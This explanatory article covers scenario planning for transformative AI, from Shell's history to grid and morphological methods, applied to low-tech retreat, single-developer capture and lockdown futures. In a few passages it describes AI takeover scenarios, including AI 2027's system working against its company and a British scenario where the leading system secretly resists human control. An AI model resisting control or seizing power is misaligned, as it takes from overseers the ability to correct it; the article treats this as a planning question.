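# Scenario planning for transformative AI: low-tech retreat, capture by one developer, and lockdown

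## What scenario planning is and why it is used for advanced AI

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners write several detailed accounts of how things could go, then ask how a proposed plan would fare in each. Military strategists began using the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Researchers now apply it to transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The futures they consider differ widely and include a low-tech retreat, capture by one developer, and lockdown.

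In the techno-pastoral future, people choose to live simple, low-tech lives. Either they have given up advanced AI altogether, or it runs out of sight and acts only when something threatens humanity as a whole. Small towns grow much of their own food, few people own a computer, and hardly anyone wants the old world back.

In the single-developer future, one company, or a few people inside it, controls AI so far ahead of everyone else's that nobody can overrule them, even through elections or lawsuits. Daily life might be comfortable, even rich, but the people who direct the company's systems decide what everyone else gets.

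In the lockdown future, an authority watches and restricts people closely enough to stop anyone from building or using dangerous technology. Inspectors track every advanced chip, and software scans messages and research notes for signs of forbidden work. The catastrophe the authority fears does not happen, but people lose most of their privacy.

Versions of all three scenarios appear in *60+ Possible Futures*, a list on the online forum LessWrong that gives each future a line or two. In one entry, humanity lives on sustainably, stops innovating and eventually forgets the idea of general AI. In another, a small group of people at a company such as OpenAI aligns a powerful AI to its own interests and rules the world. In a third, a world government bans AI research and records every keystroke to enforce the ban. Entries this short can name a possibility but give a planner little to work with.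 A scenario also has to explain details such as who reads the keystrokes and what happens when the people in charge retire or start to disagree.

### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go. Planners write one to prepare for that future, not to predict it. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, which anyone can later score against what happened. A plan is a set of actions somebody intends to take.

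*My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a forecast for AI that can do most office work. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A scenario on the same subject might describe a company that builds such a system in 2031, never sells it, and uses it for its own research, so that competitors fall further behind every month. A plan might be a government rule requiring developers to submit powerful systems for testing before selling them.

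Comparing a plan with a scenario can expose a gap in the plan. For example, if a rule applies only to AI systems that are sold, it would not cover a company's best system in a scenario where the company never sells it. A forecast of when AGI will arrive would not reveal this gap, however accurate it was, because it doesn't address who keeps the system.

The forecast has the advantage that anyone can measure how accurate it was. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over a set of questions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If AGI arrives in 2033, the 50% for AGI by 2034 scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and the 75% for AGI by 2045 scores 0.0625. The scenario about the company in 2031 cannot be scored this way. Even if no such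 company exists that year, the scenario will have been worth writing if it led officials to fix their rule. It would have been a bad scenario if it contradicted itself or had no bearing on anything the officials could decide.

Some work is both a scenario and a forecast. The AI Futures Project, in *Our first project*, describes its long narrative *AI 2027* as a "scenario forecast". In the narrative, AI agents are on the rise by 2026, coding is fully automatic in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, happens late that year. The narrative then splits into two endings, one in which AI takes over and one that the group calls utopia, "sort of". Because the narrative gives dates, readers can check it as a forecast. A missed date would count against the forecast but would not by itself stop the narrative from being useful for thinking through the two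 endings.

### Kahn, Wack and Schwartz

The American physicist Herman Kahn is usually credited with the method. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, he analysed what a nuclear war would do and how a country might survive one. There had been no nuclear wars between armed powers to study, so he reasoned through imagined ones. In 1961 he helped to found the Hudson Institute, which later ran similar exercises for large companies. Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others were developing a similar method in France at the same time. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, describe how the two schools diverged, with the Americans coming to attach probabilities to their scenarios and the French caring more about which future ought to happen. Shell's planners avoided both approaches and cared most that a scenario was plausible.

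Shell had begun working toward scenario planning in 1965, when a manager put an employee, Ted Newland, in what Newland remembered as "a little cubicle on the 18th floor" and told him to think about the future. That year the company also brought in the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system that projected its business six years ahead. The system got a good deal wrong, and Shell dropped it in the early 1970s. Newland and a French colleague, Pierre Wack, had by then taken part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) dates the exercise to 1967 and traces Shell's early scenarios to the exercise's two main results, a harmonious world of free trade and a "world of internal contradictions" full of protectionism and state control.

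Wack, who went on to lead the scenario work in London, gave the best-known argument for scenario planning. He wrote that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so they fail when the world changes, which is when a company most needs them. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) cites the predictions five prominent forecasters made for the American economy in the summer of 1981. Their median prediction for 1982 was 2.1% growth, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

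His alternative began by separating what was already settled from what was still open. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can tell that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that. Wack called settled outcomes like these predetermined elements. He looked for them in the oil business by studying each producing country's interests. Iran's reserves, measured in years of production, fell steeply in all of Shell's 1971 scenarios. The team concluded that Iran would eventually stop trying to pump more oil and seek a higher price instead, but the timing and size of the price increase remained uncertain.

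In 1976 Wack took up "Voluntary Simplicity", a notion from the Stanford Research Institute that people might choose to live with less, which bears on the techno-pastoral future. Jefferson (2022), who was Shell's chief economist and on the same team as Wack, recalls in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* being highly sceptical of the idea. He thought a better guide to behaviour was the rebound effect, in which people who use energy more efficiently tend to spend the saving on more consumption.

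Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, carried the method to other organisations. In the late 1980s, he, Wack and another Shell colleague founded the Global Business Network, a consultancy that trained the leaders of large multinationals. Much of today's scenario planning derives from Shell's method. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report estimating that 85% of the scenario studies surveyed for it drew on Shell's process.

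### How much Shell gained

That influence rests partly on a success story. According to the management-training site Mind Tools, Wack's team warned Shell's executives of an oil shock before one came in October 1973, and Shell rose from the seventh most profitable oil company to the second within a year. The site values the planners' work at billions of dollars. In an anniversary brochure, Shell (2013) also traces the reputation of its scenario work to 1973. The *Harvard Business Review* was slightly more careful in its introduction to Wack's article, saying that the planners had prepared Shell's management for the eventuality of the crisis, "if not the timing".

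The scenarios were less prescient than this suggests. According to Jefferson, a Shell study from January 1971 did not allow for an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In January 1973, nine months before the embargo, the planners' highest price was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had privately told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, and he reports that the actual rise was in line with that. Even the planners' highest price was therefore far too low, but they did get the direction right. Several of their scenarios had a sharp break in price and supply before 1980, and in May 1973 they circulated a separate warning about the danger to industrial economies, based on an assumption they admitted was extreme.

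The work also led Shell into an expensive mistake, which accounts of its success with scenarios rarely mention. The 1971 scenarios suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a gas-cooled reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought out its share.

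Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario operation and found "no solid examples" of the company having anticipated events better than others. They called the story of the 1970s oil crises mythology. Their verdict is the most telling because they had reason to be kind, as Wilkinson had spent nearly a decade on the scenario team and Kupers had been a senior executive at Shell. Andersson, working from the scenario archives, also writes of "mythologization", and adds that Shell used the scenarios to influence governments and its own managers as well as to prepare for surprises.

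Oil companies in general made very large profits when the price jumped, so Shell's profits are weak evidence for its planning. There is better evidence for a smaller benefit. When the embargo came, Shell's top committee had already considered a comparable scenario, and Jefferson, who does not flatter the early work, thought the habit of considering alternative futures was a huge advantage in the turmoil. According to the magazine's introduction to Wack's article, Shell also avoided a later fall in prices by selling its surplus oil in 1981, while others were stockpiling after war broke out between Iran and Iraq. That may well be a real gain, though the introduction doesn't say how large it was.

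### Why planners turn to scenarios for AI

By December 2026, AI is contributing to work at the limits of human ability. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Sloan 2026, *The human voice*), a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found the proof with the help of AI. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are in ordinary use. AI has not yet changed society as much as the industrial revolution did, and no system is a superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. People disagree about how long change on that scale or superintelligence will take, and about who would be in control.

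Forecasters normally start by finding similar past events and counting how they turned out, but the largest questions about AI have no such precedents. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, points out that nobody can compare how often humanity has come safely through the arrival of transformative AI with how often it has failed.

Expert opinion is not a reliable guide to how AI will develop. Convergence Analysis cites a large survey of AI researchers whose answers differed widely and shifted with the wording of the questions. People who specialise in forecasting have done only somewhat better. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' predictions, were only slightly better than chance. A second analysis, of other AI questions, found a better result, with a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions,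 where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The analysis still concluded that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

The Forecasting Research Institute then had experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, debate the risk of human extinction for months, with incentives to persuade one another. The experts began with much higher estimates of the risk from AI, and after millions of words of argument the two sides had still not converged.

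Disagreement would matter less if mistakes could be reversed. Shell could sell its share of a reactor, but some outcomes of advanced AI would be permanent. Convergence Analysis includes extinction, permanent human disempowerment and lasting dystopia among these. Small risks of this kind also accumulate. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Planners cannot learn by trial and error here, so they have good reason to ask how a plan would do in futures that seem unlikely as well as in the one that seems likeliest.

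The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used scenarios to advise policymakers, partly because reports about AI's capabilities conflicted and interested parties wanted different things. The resulting paper, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, describes five scenarios, ranging from a stall in progress to an intelligence explosion. Officials can test a policy against each one to see where it would fail.

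One objection to scenario planning is that if experts cannot forecast AI, their scenarios should not be trusted either. A scenario does claim less than a forecast, since its writers need only show that something could happen. But they still have to choose a few futures out of a vast number, and that choice draws on the same doubtful judgement. Convergence Analysis notes that a plan that worked in every scenario would be ideal, but that most plans will work in some and fail in others. Planners therefore also have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

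For that reason, the group recommends using scenarios alongside forecasting, particularly to find out which questions are worth forecasting. For example, officials in the government with the testing rule might have spent years asking forecasters when AGI would arrive. After reading the scenario, they could ask the more useful question of how likely the leading developer is to keep its best system to itself.

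## Building a set of distinct scenarios

The officials with the testing rule saw its gap only because somebody had written a scenario in which a company keeps its best system to itself. If the writer had imagined only companies that sell everything they build, the rule would have looked sound. Planners build a set of scenarios in steps and record the futures they reject so that they don't depend on whichever futures come to mind first.

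### From a decision to a set of stories

Scenario planning starts with choosing the decision to be made and the date to plan for. Suppose the officials are deciding whether to extend their rule to systems that developers never sell, and want a rule that will still work in 2035. Without a specific decision in mind, they could not tell which facts about the future matter. The date affects what they can treat as settled. Chip factories take years to build, so the supply of chips is nearly fixed for 2027 but could change a lot by 2035.

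Scenarios should leave out the decision they are meant to inform. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British officials to plan with and leaves the British government's own policies out of all five. A department can then add its policy to each future and see what difference the policy makes.

Planners next list the driving forces, meaning anything that could affect how events unfold, such as public opinion, the price of electricity or a war over Taiwan. The list soon gets long. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 forces for its 2025 scenarios.

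Planners then rank the forces by how much each matters to the decision and how uncertain it is. They drop the forces that matter little and include in every scenario those that matter but are settled, which Wack called predetermined elements. The British team treats further progress in AI as predetermined. Even the lowest capability score in its scenarios stands for systems substantially better than those of 2026. The remaining forces are the key uncertainties, the questions that matter greatly and that nobody can yet answer.

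Key uncertainties work best when they are independent of one another. If two always move together, some combinations of them cannot happen and some scenarios differ only in name. CFG kept nine forces. It left out job losses because they would largely follow from how autonomous AI becomes, and a public backlash because it would act mainly through other factors already under consideration, such as a treaty.

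After that, planners combine the possible answers, throw out combinations that contradict themselves, and write stories about a few of the rest. Each story has to cover both what the world is like and how it got that way. CFG wrote its drafts year by year, and when a scenario had no powerful open-weight models (AI models that anyone can download and run), CFG explained why.

CFG then showed the drafts to 20 experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry, and their comments changed the set. In the first draft of one scenario, an arms race between the United States and China led to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought the two countries might instead settle into a long, cautious rivalry. The two outcomes call for different policies, so CFG kept both as separate endings.

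### Two axes and four worlds

Planners can combine the answers in several ways, and the simplest set of scenarios varies the answer to only one question. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), varies how fast AI progresses. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper gives reasons for and against each, and a historical precedent where there is one. A stall would resemble the history of passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

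A set like this is easy to follow, but events can quickly overtake part of it. In the stall scenario, the best AI systems of 2030 succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert four hours. The paper used evidence up to October 2025. By the time it came out in February 2026, the task length at that success rate had already reached 12 hours, according to measurements that the Government Office for Science cites. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. The four scenarios also differ only in what AI can do, so officials worried about who controls it would learn little from them.

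Planners can create a grid of four worlds by choosing two questions and combining two opposite answers to each. Schwartz's Global Business Network popularized this method, which remains one of the most common. Here is a grid for the three futures.

| | One body controls advanced AI | No single body controls it |
|---|---|---|
| **Most people use it heavily** | Single-developer future | A free and plural world |
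| **Few people use it** | Lockdown future | Techno-pastoral future |

The three futures fill three corners of the grid. The fourth corner holds another future worth considering, in which many developers compete, people use AI for most things, and nobody can dictate terms to everyone else. A planner who started from the three stories might never have noticed it. The grid is also quick to draw, and anyone in the room can challenge it.

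Its weakness is that it covers only two questions. A mild public regulator that allows a few uses of AI would share a corner with an authority that reads everyone's messages. The choice of axes can also leave a corner with no plausible scenario. If the axes were "how much compute do developers have?" and "how capable is AI?", planners would struggle to write a story for very capable AI trained on almost no compute.

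Each question used to build scenarios can have more than two answers. Convergence Analysis builds a three-by-three grid from three views of when AGI will arrive and three views of how hard it will be to make AI safe. It uses the grid to explain why planners should consider these questions together. Whether AGI would be better in five years or twenty may depend on how hard safety is. The later date would give people longer to prepare, but if making AI safe turns out to be easy, the earlier date could be better because the benefits would come sooner.

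CFG's *The future of AI* also has two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of advanced AI development. CFG built its five scenarios from the nine forces and added the axes afterwards as a map for readers. The grid has only four corners for the five scenarios, and CFG warns that their positions are approximate.

### Morphological analysis

When planners have more than two or three questions, they use a table. Each column has a question at the top and its possible answers below, and taking one answer from each column gives a possible world. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed this technique in the 1940s and called it morphological analysis.

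The number of possible worlds grows quickly as questions are added, since *k* questions with *m* answers each give *m*ᵏ combinations. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through them directly at about four to six questions. It describes a study by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 questions, with 47 answers in all, produced 15,116,544 combinations.

The solution is to check pairs of answers. If two answers cannot both be true, every combination that contains both can be removed. The 47 answers in the Kilian study form fewer than 1,081 pairs, which a patient team could check by hand. Kilian and colleagues instead surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters in their forecasts. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios can be no more accurate than the experts' forecasts.

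CFG turned its nine forces into yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. That gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, and 144 possible pairs of answers to two different questions. Each pair appears in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the total.

CFG ruled out scenarios that combine an arms race between the United States and China with AI that cannot speed up AI research at least threefold. It reasoned that without that speedup, AI would probably not become a national security priority. This reasoning is open to doubt, because governments can race for a technology that they only expect to become decisive.

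CFG dropped another pair for a different reason. It thought powerful open-weight models might well exist without large-scale misuse, but decided that futures with misuse were more relevant to policymakers. This kept the set small, but anyone who sees only the finished scenarios could mistake a future CFG found less useful for one it thought impossible. CFG published its reasons, so readers can check why it left a future out.

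CFG drew about ten main narratives from the remaining combinations, and after review it had five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings. One ending of Big AI, "Silicon blackmail", comes close to the single-developer future. In it, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them.

The British government developed its scenarios in a similar way. In 2023 the Government Office for Science, with help from more than 70 experts, chose five key uncertainties and gave each two extreme answers, which made 32 combinations. The team checked the answers against one another in pairs, which left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. There were 40 pairs to check, more than the 32 combinations, so checking pairs saved no work, but it did make the team think about why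 two answers might not fit together.

The June 2026 edition has six key uncertainties, because reviewers of the earlier work objected that it mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. The table below gives each scenario's score on all six, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | Capability | Access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
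| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but life in Britain is very different. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, wages rise and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, profits flow abroad, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Because the team kept AI capability the same while changing other assumptions, officials who compare the two scenarios can see that much depends on things other than how good AI gets.

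The table also has no scenario in which people have very capable AI but make little use of it. The Government Office for Science says it generally assumed that better AI would lead to more use, but acknowledges that laws, culture or restricted access could prevent this. The techno-pastoral future belongs in this missing category if people have given up AI that works, as does a future in which a company builds the best system in the world and never sells it.

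### Ready-made futures

Planners can also start from types of future that others have worked out. The best-known set comes from Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, who concluded that people's images of the future fall into four types. In continued growth, the economy keeps expanding much as before. In collapse, society falls apart or becomes much simpler. In discipline, people limit growth for the sake of something they value more, such as survival, fairness or their faith. In transformation, a new technology or a change in human beings makes the old ways of life obsolete.

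A team using this method writes one story of each type about its own subject. It must include collapse even if the topic is depressing, and discipline even if it seems old-fashioned. It also should not assume that collapse is simply the worst case, because, as Dator pointed out, some people would welcome a simpler life.

The three futures here are unevenly spread across Dator's types. The techno-pastoral and lockdown futures are both forms of discipline, the first based on shared values and the second on force. The single-developer future is a transformation. None of the three describes continued growth or collapse.

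The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* gives a longer, AI-specific list. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises its twelve outcomes, which the table below groups by who is in charge. "Uploads" are human minds copied into computers.

| Who is in charge | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because everyone respects property rights |
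| | Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace with no private property and a guaranteed income |
| A restrained or kindly AI | Benevolent Dictator | AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| | Protector God | AI quietly promotes happiness and hides so well that many people doubt it exists |
| | Gatekeeper | AI interferes only to stop anyone building another superintelligence |
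| People who control a superintelligence | Enslaved God | They confine it and use it to produce enormous wealth and new technology, for good or ill |
| An AI that displaces people | Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity |
| | Descendants | AI replaces humanity gently, and people regard it as a worthy heir |
| | Zookeeper | AI keeps some unhappy humans around |
| People, with no superintelligence | 1984 | A surveillance state bans some AI research for good |
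| | Reversion | Society goes back to pre-industrial technology, in the style of the Amish |
| Nobody | Self-destruction | Humanity dies out from another cause before it builds a superintelligence |

Each of the three futures resembles at least one scenario here. "1984" is a version of lockdown, and "Enslaved God" becomes the single-developer future if the people in control all work for one company. "Reversion" is the low-tech retreat in which people give up AI. If they keep AI but it runs out of sight, "Protector God" is closer. "Gatekeeper" matches less closely. Its AI also stays in the background, but helper robots are everywhere.

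*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, gives a shorter list: a fizzle, in which AI disappoints, and four worlds in which it doesn't. In "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI remains a tool and causes a change as large as the industrial revolution, for the better in the first and for the worse in the second. In "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse", it becomes something like an alien civilisation, which looks after people in the first and wipes them out in the second. Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extreme cases and did not try to cover every possibility. They note that some people might see a world as Futurama while others living in it see a dystopia. A planner should therefore describe what happens in a scenario before deciding whether it is good.

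Ready-made lists take little effort to use, and they draw attention to futures that a team might prefer to ignore. But the people who wrote them did not have the team's decision in mind. Tegmark's outcomes, for example, describe where the world ends up, sometimes forever, whereas officials choosing a testing rule need to know what happens in the next ten years.

### One story told year by year

The remaining method puts most of the effort into a single story. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 looks like*, which follows one detailed timeline. CFG later drew on it for ideas about which forces to track, including the supply of compute and competition between organisations.

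*AI 2027* is a longer work of the same kind. Its writers drafted one period, asked what would follow from it, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. Late in 2027 the company finds signs that its best system is working against it. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to slow down or keep going, knowing that China is close behind.

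In one ending, the committee keeps going, and the AI systems gain control and eventually kill nearly everyone. The writers finished this ending first, then added another because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In the second ending, the committee restricts the suspect system and has researchers build one whose reasoning people can read, and life becomes very prosperous. But a small committee still controls superintelligence, so this ending is close to the single-developer future.

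Writing a scenario month by month exposes gaps that a table would hide. The writer has to explain who gives the AI access to the factories and why they trust it, whereas a table would reduce all of this to "AI takes over" in one cell. The branch point also helps planners by identifying a decision that a great deal depends on.

CFG borrowed this device for its own scenarios, several of which share an opening and then diverge after some event. In Plateau, the event is a training run in early 2027, on which an imaginary company stakes its future. The run uses five times the compute of any earlier public model. If the result disappoints, investors leave, and cheaper AI spreads slowly and fairly safely. If it succeeds, rivals copy the breakthrough within months. By December 2027 somebody has removed the safeguards from a downloadable model, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

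A story this detailed is unlikely to come true exactly as written. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A single story also leaves out what else could have happened, so it works best alongside a table of the alternatives.

### The three futures in a table of 81

A table of four questions with three possible answers each is small enough to check by hand but still distinguishes the three futures. In the table below, controlling the strongest AI means being able to decide who may use it and for what.

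| Question | Techno-pastoral future | Single-developer future | Lockdown future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the strongest AI? | No single body | One company | A public authority |
| How much do people use it? | Hardly at all | For nearly everything | For approved purposes only |
| How closely does anyone watch people? | Hardly at all | Through the AI they use | In nearly everything they do |
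| How easily could people undo the arrangement? | Easily | Practically not at all | With great difficulty |

No two futures share an answer to any question, so the columns also list all the possible answers. "No single body" covers a world with many competing developers, one where nobody has advanced AI, and one where an AI runs unseen with no person directing it.

The answers about whether each arrangement could be undone are the most debatable. People who have given up AI could take it up again unless a hidden AI prevented them. A lockdown run by human inspectors could fail if enough of them refused to do their jobs. If AI did the inspecting, the lockdown might be practically impossible to undo, which would make a different combination of answers and arguably a worse world.

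Four questions with three possible answers each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. There are six pairs of questions, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of answers, so a team has 54 pairs of answers to check. Each time the team rules out a pair of answers, it removes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, because the other two questions can still have any of their three answers.

Some pairs contradict each other by definition. If no single body can decide what people may use AI for, nobody can hold everyone to approved purposes. Removing the combinations that include both "no single body" and "approved purposes only" leaves 72.

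Other pairs are only implausible. When an authority watches nearly everything people do, its opponents can hardly organise without its knowledge, so a team might also strike out the pairing of that answer with "easily". This pair also appears in nine combinations, but one has already been removed, so 64 are left. The judgement could be wrong, because a parliament might pass an emergency surveillance law that expires after a year unless members renew it. A team that takes this possibility seriously should keep the pair.

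Some conflicts appear only when three answers are combined. Suppose one company controls the strongest AI, people use it for nearly everything, and there is little surveillance. Any two of these answers can be compatible, but all three are hard to combine because the company would handle almost everything its customers wrote and did. A triplet leaves one question open, so ruling it out removes only three combinations, which brings the total to 61.

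Keeping pairs that only look wrong is just as important. "One company" with "hardly at all" for use describes a company that keeps its best system for its own research, the case that exposed the gap in the testing rule. The pair may seem odd because companies normally want customers.

There is no rule for choosing three futures out of 61. Looking for the greatest contrast does not settle the choice, because the full table of 81 contains 216 sets of three in which, as here, no two futures share an answer. (Any of the 81 can come first, the second must differ from it on all four questions, which allows 2⁴ = 16 choices, and the third is then fixed. Dividing 81 × 16 by the six possible orders gives 216.) These three were chosen because they put different strains on a plan. For example, a plan that depends on courts would fail in the single-developer future, and one that depends on AI tools would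 fail in the techno-pastoral one.

### What the three futures leave out

Any set of three scenarios leaves out nearly all possible futures. *60+ Possible Futures* offers to add any future that seems to have at least a 0.01% chance of happening, and it is still described as a brainstorm. Three of the omissions here are serious enough to mislead a planner.

One missing scenario is AI takeover. People remain safe from AI itself in all three futures, and the table doesn't include an AI that controls itself and works against them. Tegmark's "Conquerors" and the British Take-Off scenario, in which the leading system secretly resists human control, describe this possibility. Leaving it out distorts the comparison between the other futures. A lockdown is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so if no scenario contains the catastrophe, a planner sees all the drawbacks of lockdown and none of its benefits.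 Research on keeping AI under control would look like a waste of money for the same reason.

A plateau scenario is also missing, because none of the four questions is about how capable AI becomes. The single-developer and lockdown futures make sense only if AI becomes powerful enough to be worth seizing or suppressing. Slow Burn, CFG's Plateau and the OECD paper's slower scenarios allow for less dramatic outcomes. A planner who never considers them will tend to neglect ordinary problems such as fraud and job losses, and to overrate expensive emergency measures that would do little good if progress slowed.

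The free and plural world, by contrast, is already among the 81 combinations. No single body controls the strongest AI, people use it for nearly everything, hardly anyone watches them, and they could easily undo the arrangement. This world differs from the techno-pastoral future only in how much people use AI.

Without that world, the strong contrast between the three futures could mislead planners. Everyone who uses AI for nearly everything lives under one company, and the only people who aren't closely watched have given up AI, so a planner could easily conclude that people must give up AI to stay free. The set doesn't support that conclusion, because the futures differ on every question at once and nobody can tell which difference is responsible for the loss of freedom. The British scenarios avoid this problem where they hold capability fixed. The team added Augmented Growth in the 2026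 edition, partly to better balance risks and opportunities.

Adding the missing futures to the table would make it much larger. Including the AI itself as a fourth answer to who controls the strongest AI raises the number of combinations from 81 to 108, and adding a fifth question about how capable AI becomes, with three answers, raises it to 324. But planners do not need a story for every combination. They can keep the three futures as the main set, write shorter accounts of an AI takeover, a plateau in AI capability, and a free and plural world, and check any conclusion against these accounts before acting on it.

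## The techno-pastoral future: a contented retreat to low-tech life

The techno-pastoral future has two versions. In one, usually called relinquishment, people give up advanced AI, perhaps along with a good deal of other technology. In the other, they leave a powerful AI in the background as a guardian. The two might look the same to a visitor, but the difference would become obvious in an emergency. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, people who had relinquished AI would have to deal with it themselves, whereas a guardian might deflect it before anyone had heard of it.

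How much a guardian would do depends on its purpose. *60+ Possible Futures* includes a "Lingering Pivotal Act AI", which only stops people from building another AGI, and a "Protector AI", which acts only when humanity as a whole is at risk. Only the Protector AI would deflect the asteroid, and even it would let a flood drown a valley, because the rest of humanity would survive. The list also has an "Invisible AI", which people build without realising it and which steers them without their knowledge, so they might be content with an arrangement they had not chosen.

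### Low-tech futures in books and studies

*Erewhon* (1872), a satire by the English novelist Samuel Butler, is about a traveller who finds a country that destroyed its own machines. The traveller translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded people to do it. Its fictional author fears future machines rather than existing ones, because machines are improving much faster than animals or people, and because people come to depend on them so gradually that nobody will notice when the machines become the masters. He wants to destroy every improvement of the last 300 years. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years, after arguing for years about whether to save a mangle that washerwomen use, and then fight civil wars that nearly ruin the country. Butler meant the mangle as a joke, but people who gave up AI would have to make similar decisions about spam filters and weather models.

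William Morris, the designer and socialist, imagined a happier retreat in *News from Nowhere* (1890). His narrator wakes in a future England where people make hay and carve wood for pleasure, use no money, and store manure in the Houses of Parliament. After a revolution and a civil war, people gave up one machine after another, without any ban, because they preferred what they could make by hand. They kept machines for work that everyone found tedious. Barges still move along the Thames under a power that the narrator cannot see and avoids asking about.

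Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought relinquishment into the modern debate with his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because anyone with the right knowledge might be able to make them, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and government laboratories. Joy considered leaving Earth and building defensive shields, rejected both, and concluded that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His proposal would end certain research but leave most of modern life unchanged.

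Tegmark's "Reversion" scenario goes much further, and the full version in *Life 3.0* is far darker than the one-line summary. A small group already controls a superintelligence. An engineered pandemic cuts the world's population to about 100 million and kills everyone who understands science or technology. Robots demolish the cities, teach the survivors medieval farming, and then dismantle one another, until a nuclear explosion destroys the last robots and the superintelligence. The survivors' descendants live without AI for more than a thousand years and may well be contented, but only because they don't know what happened.

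Researchers have also reached low-tech futures by more systematic methods. To work out what signs of technology astronomers might look for on other planets, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used morphological analysis to reduce 5,760 combinations to ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now. In their "Restoration" scenario, 4 billion people use simple, mostly local technology to repair the natural world and share knowledge through regional networks. They limit most outdoor lighting to dusk and dawn so they can see the night sky. In "Living with the Land", 400 million people live by subsistence, and their rituals and oral traditions discourage technology.

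Both of these societies follow a collapse. Two other scenarios in the set have an unspoiled Earth without a collapse, but their advanced technology has moved into space. In "Out of Eden", opponents of technology restore the Earth while its supporters leave. In "Deus Ex Machina", a sentient AI departs and leaves behind a few devices that provide for everybody. None of the ten scenarios describes a world that chose to give up advanced technology everywhere. Haqq-Misra and colleagues do not say which scenarios are likely, so the omission isn't evidence that such a world is impossible. Of these writers, only Morris has people give up their machines mainly because their tastes change, and this happens after a civil war.

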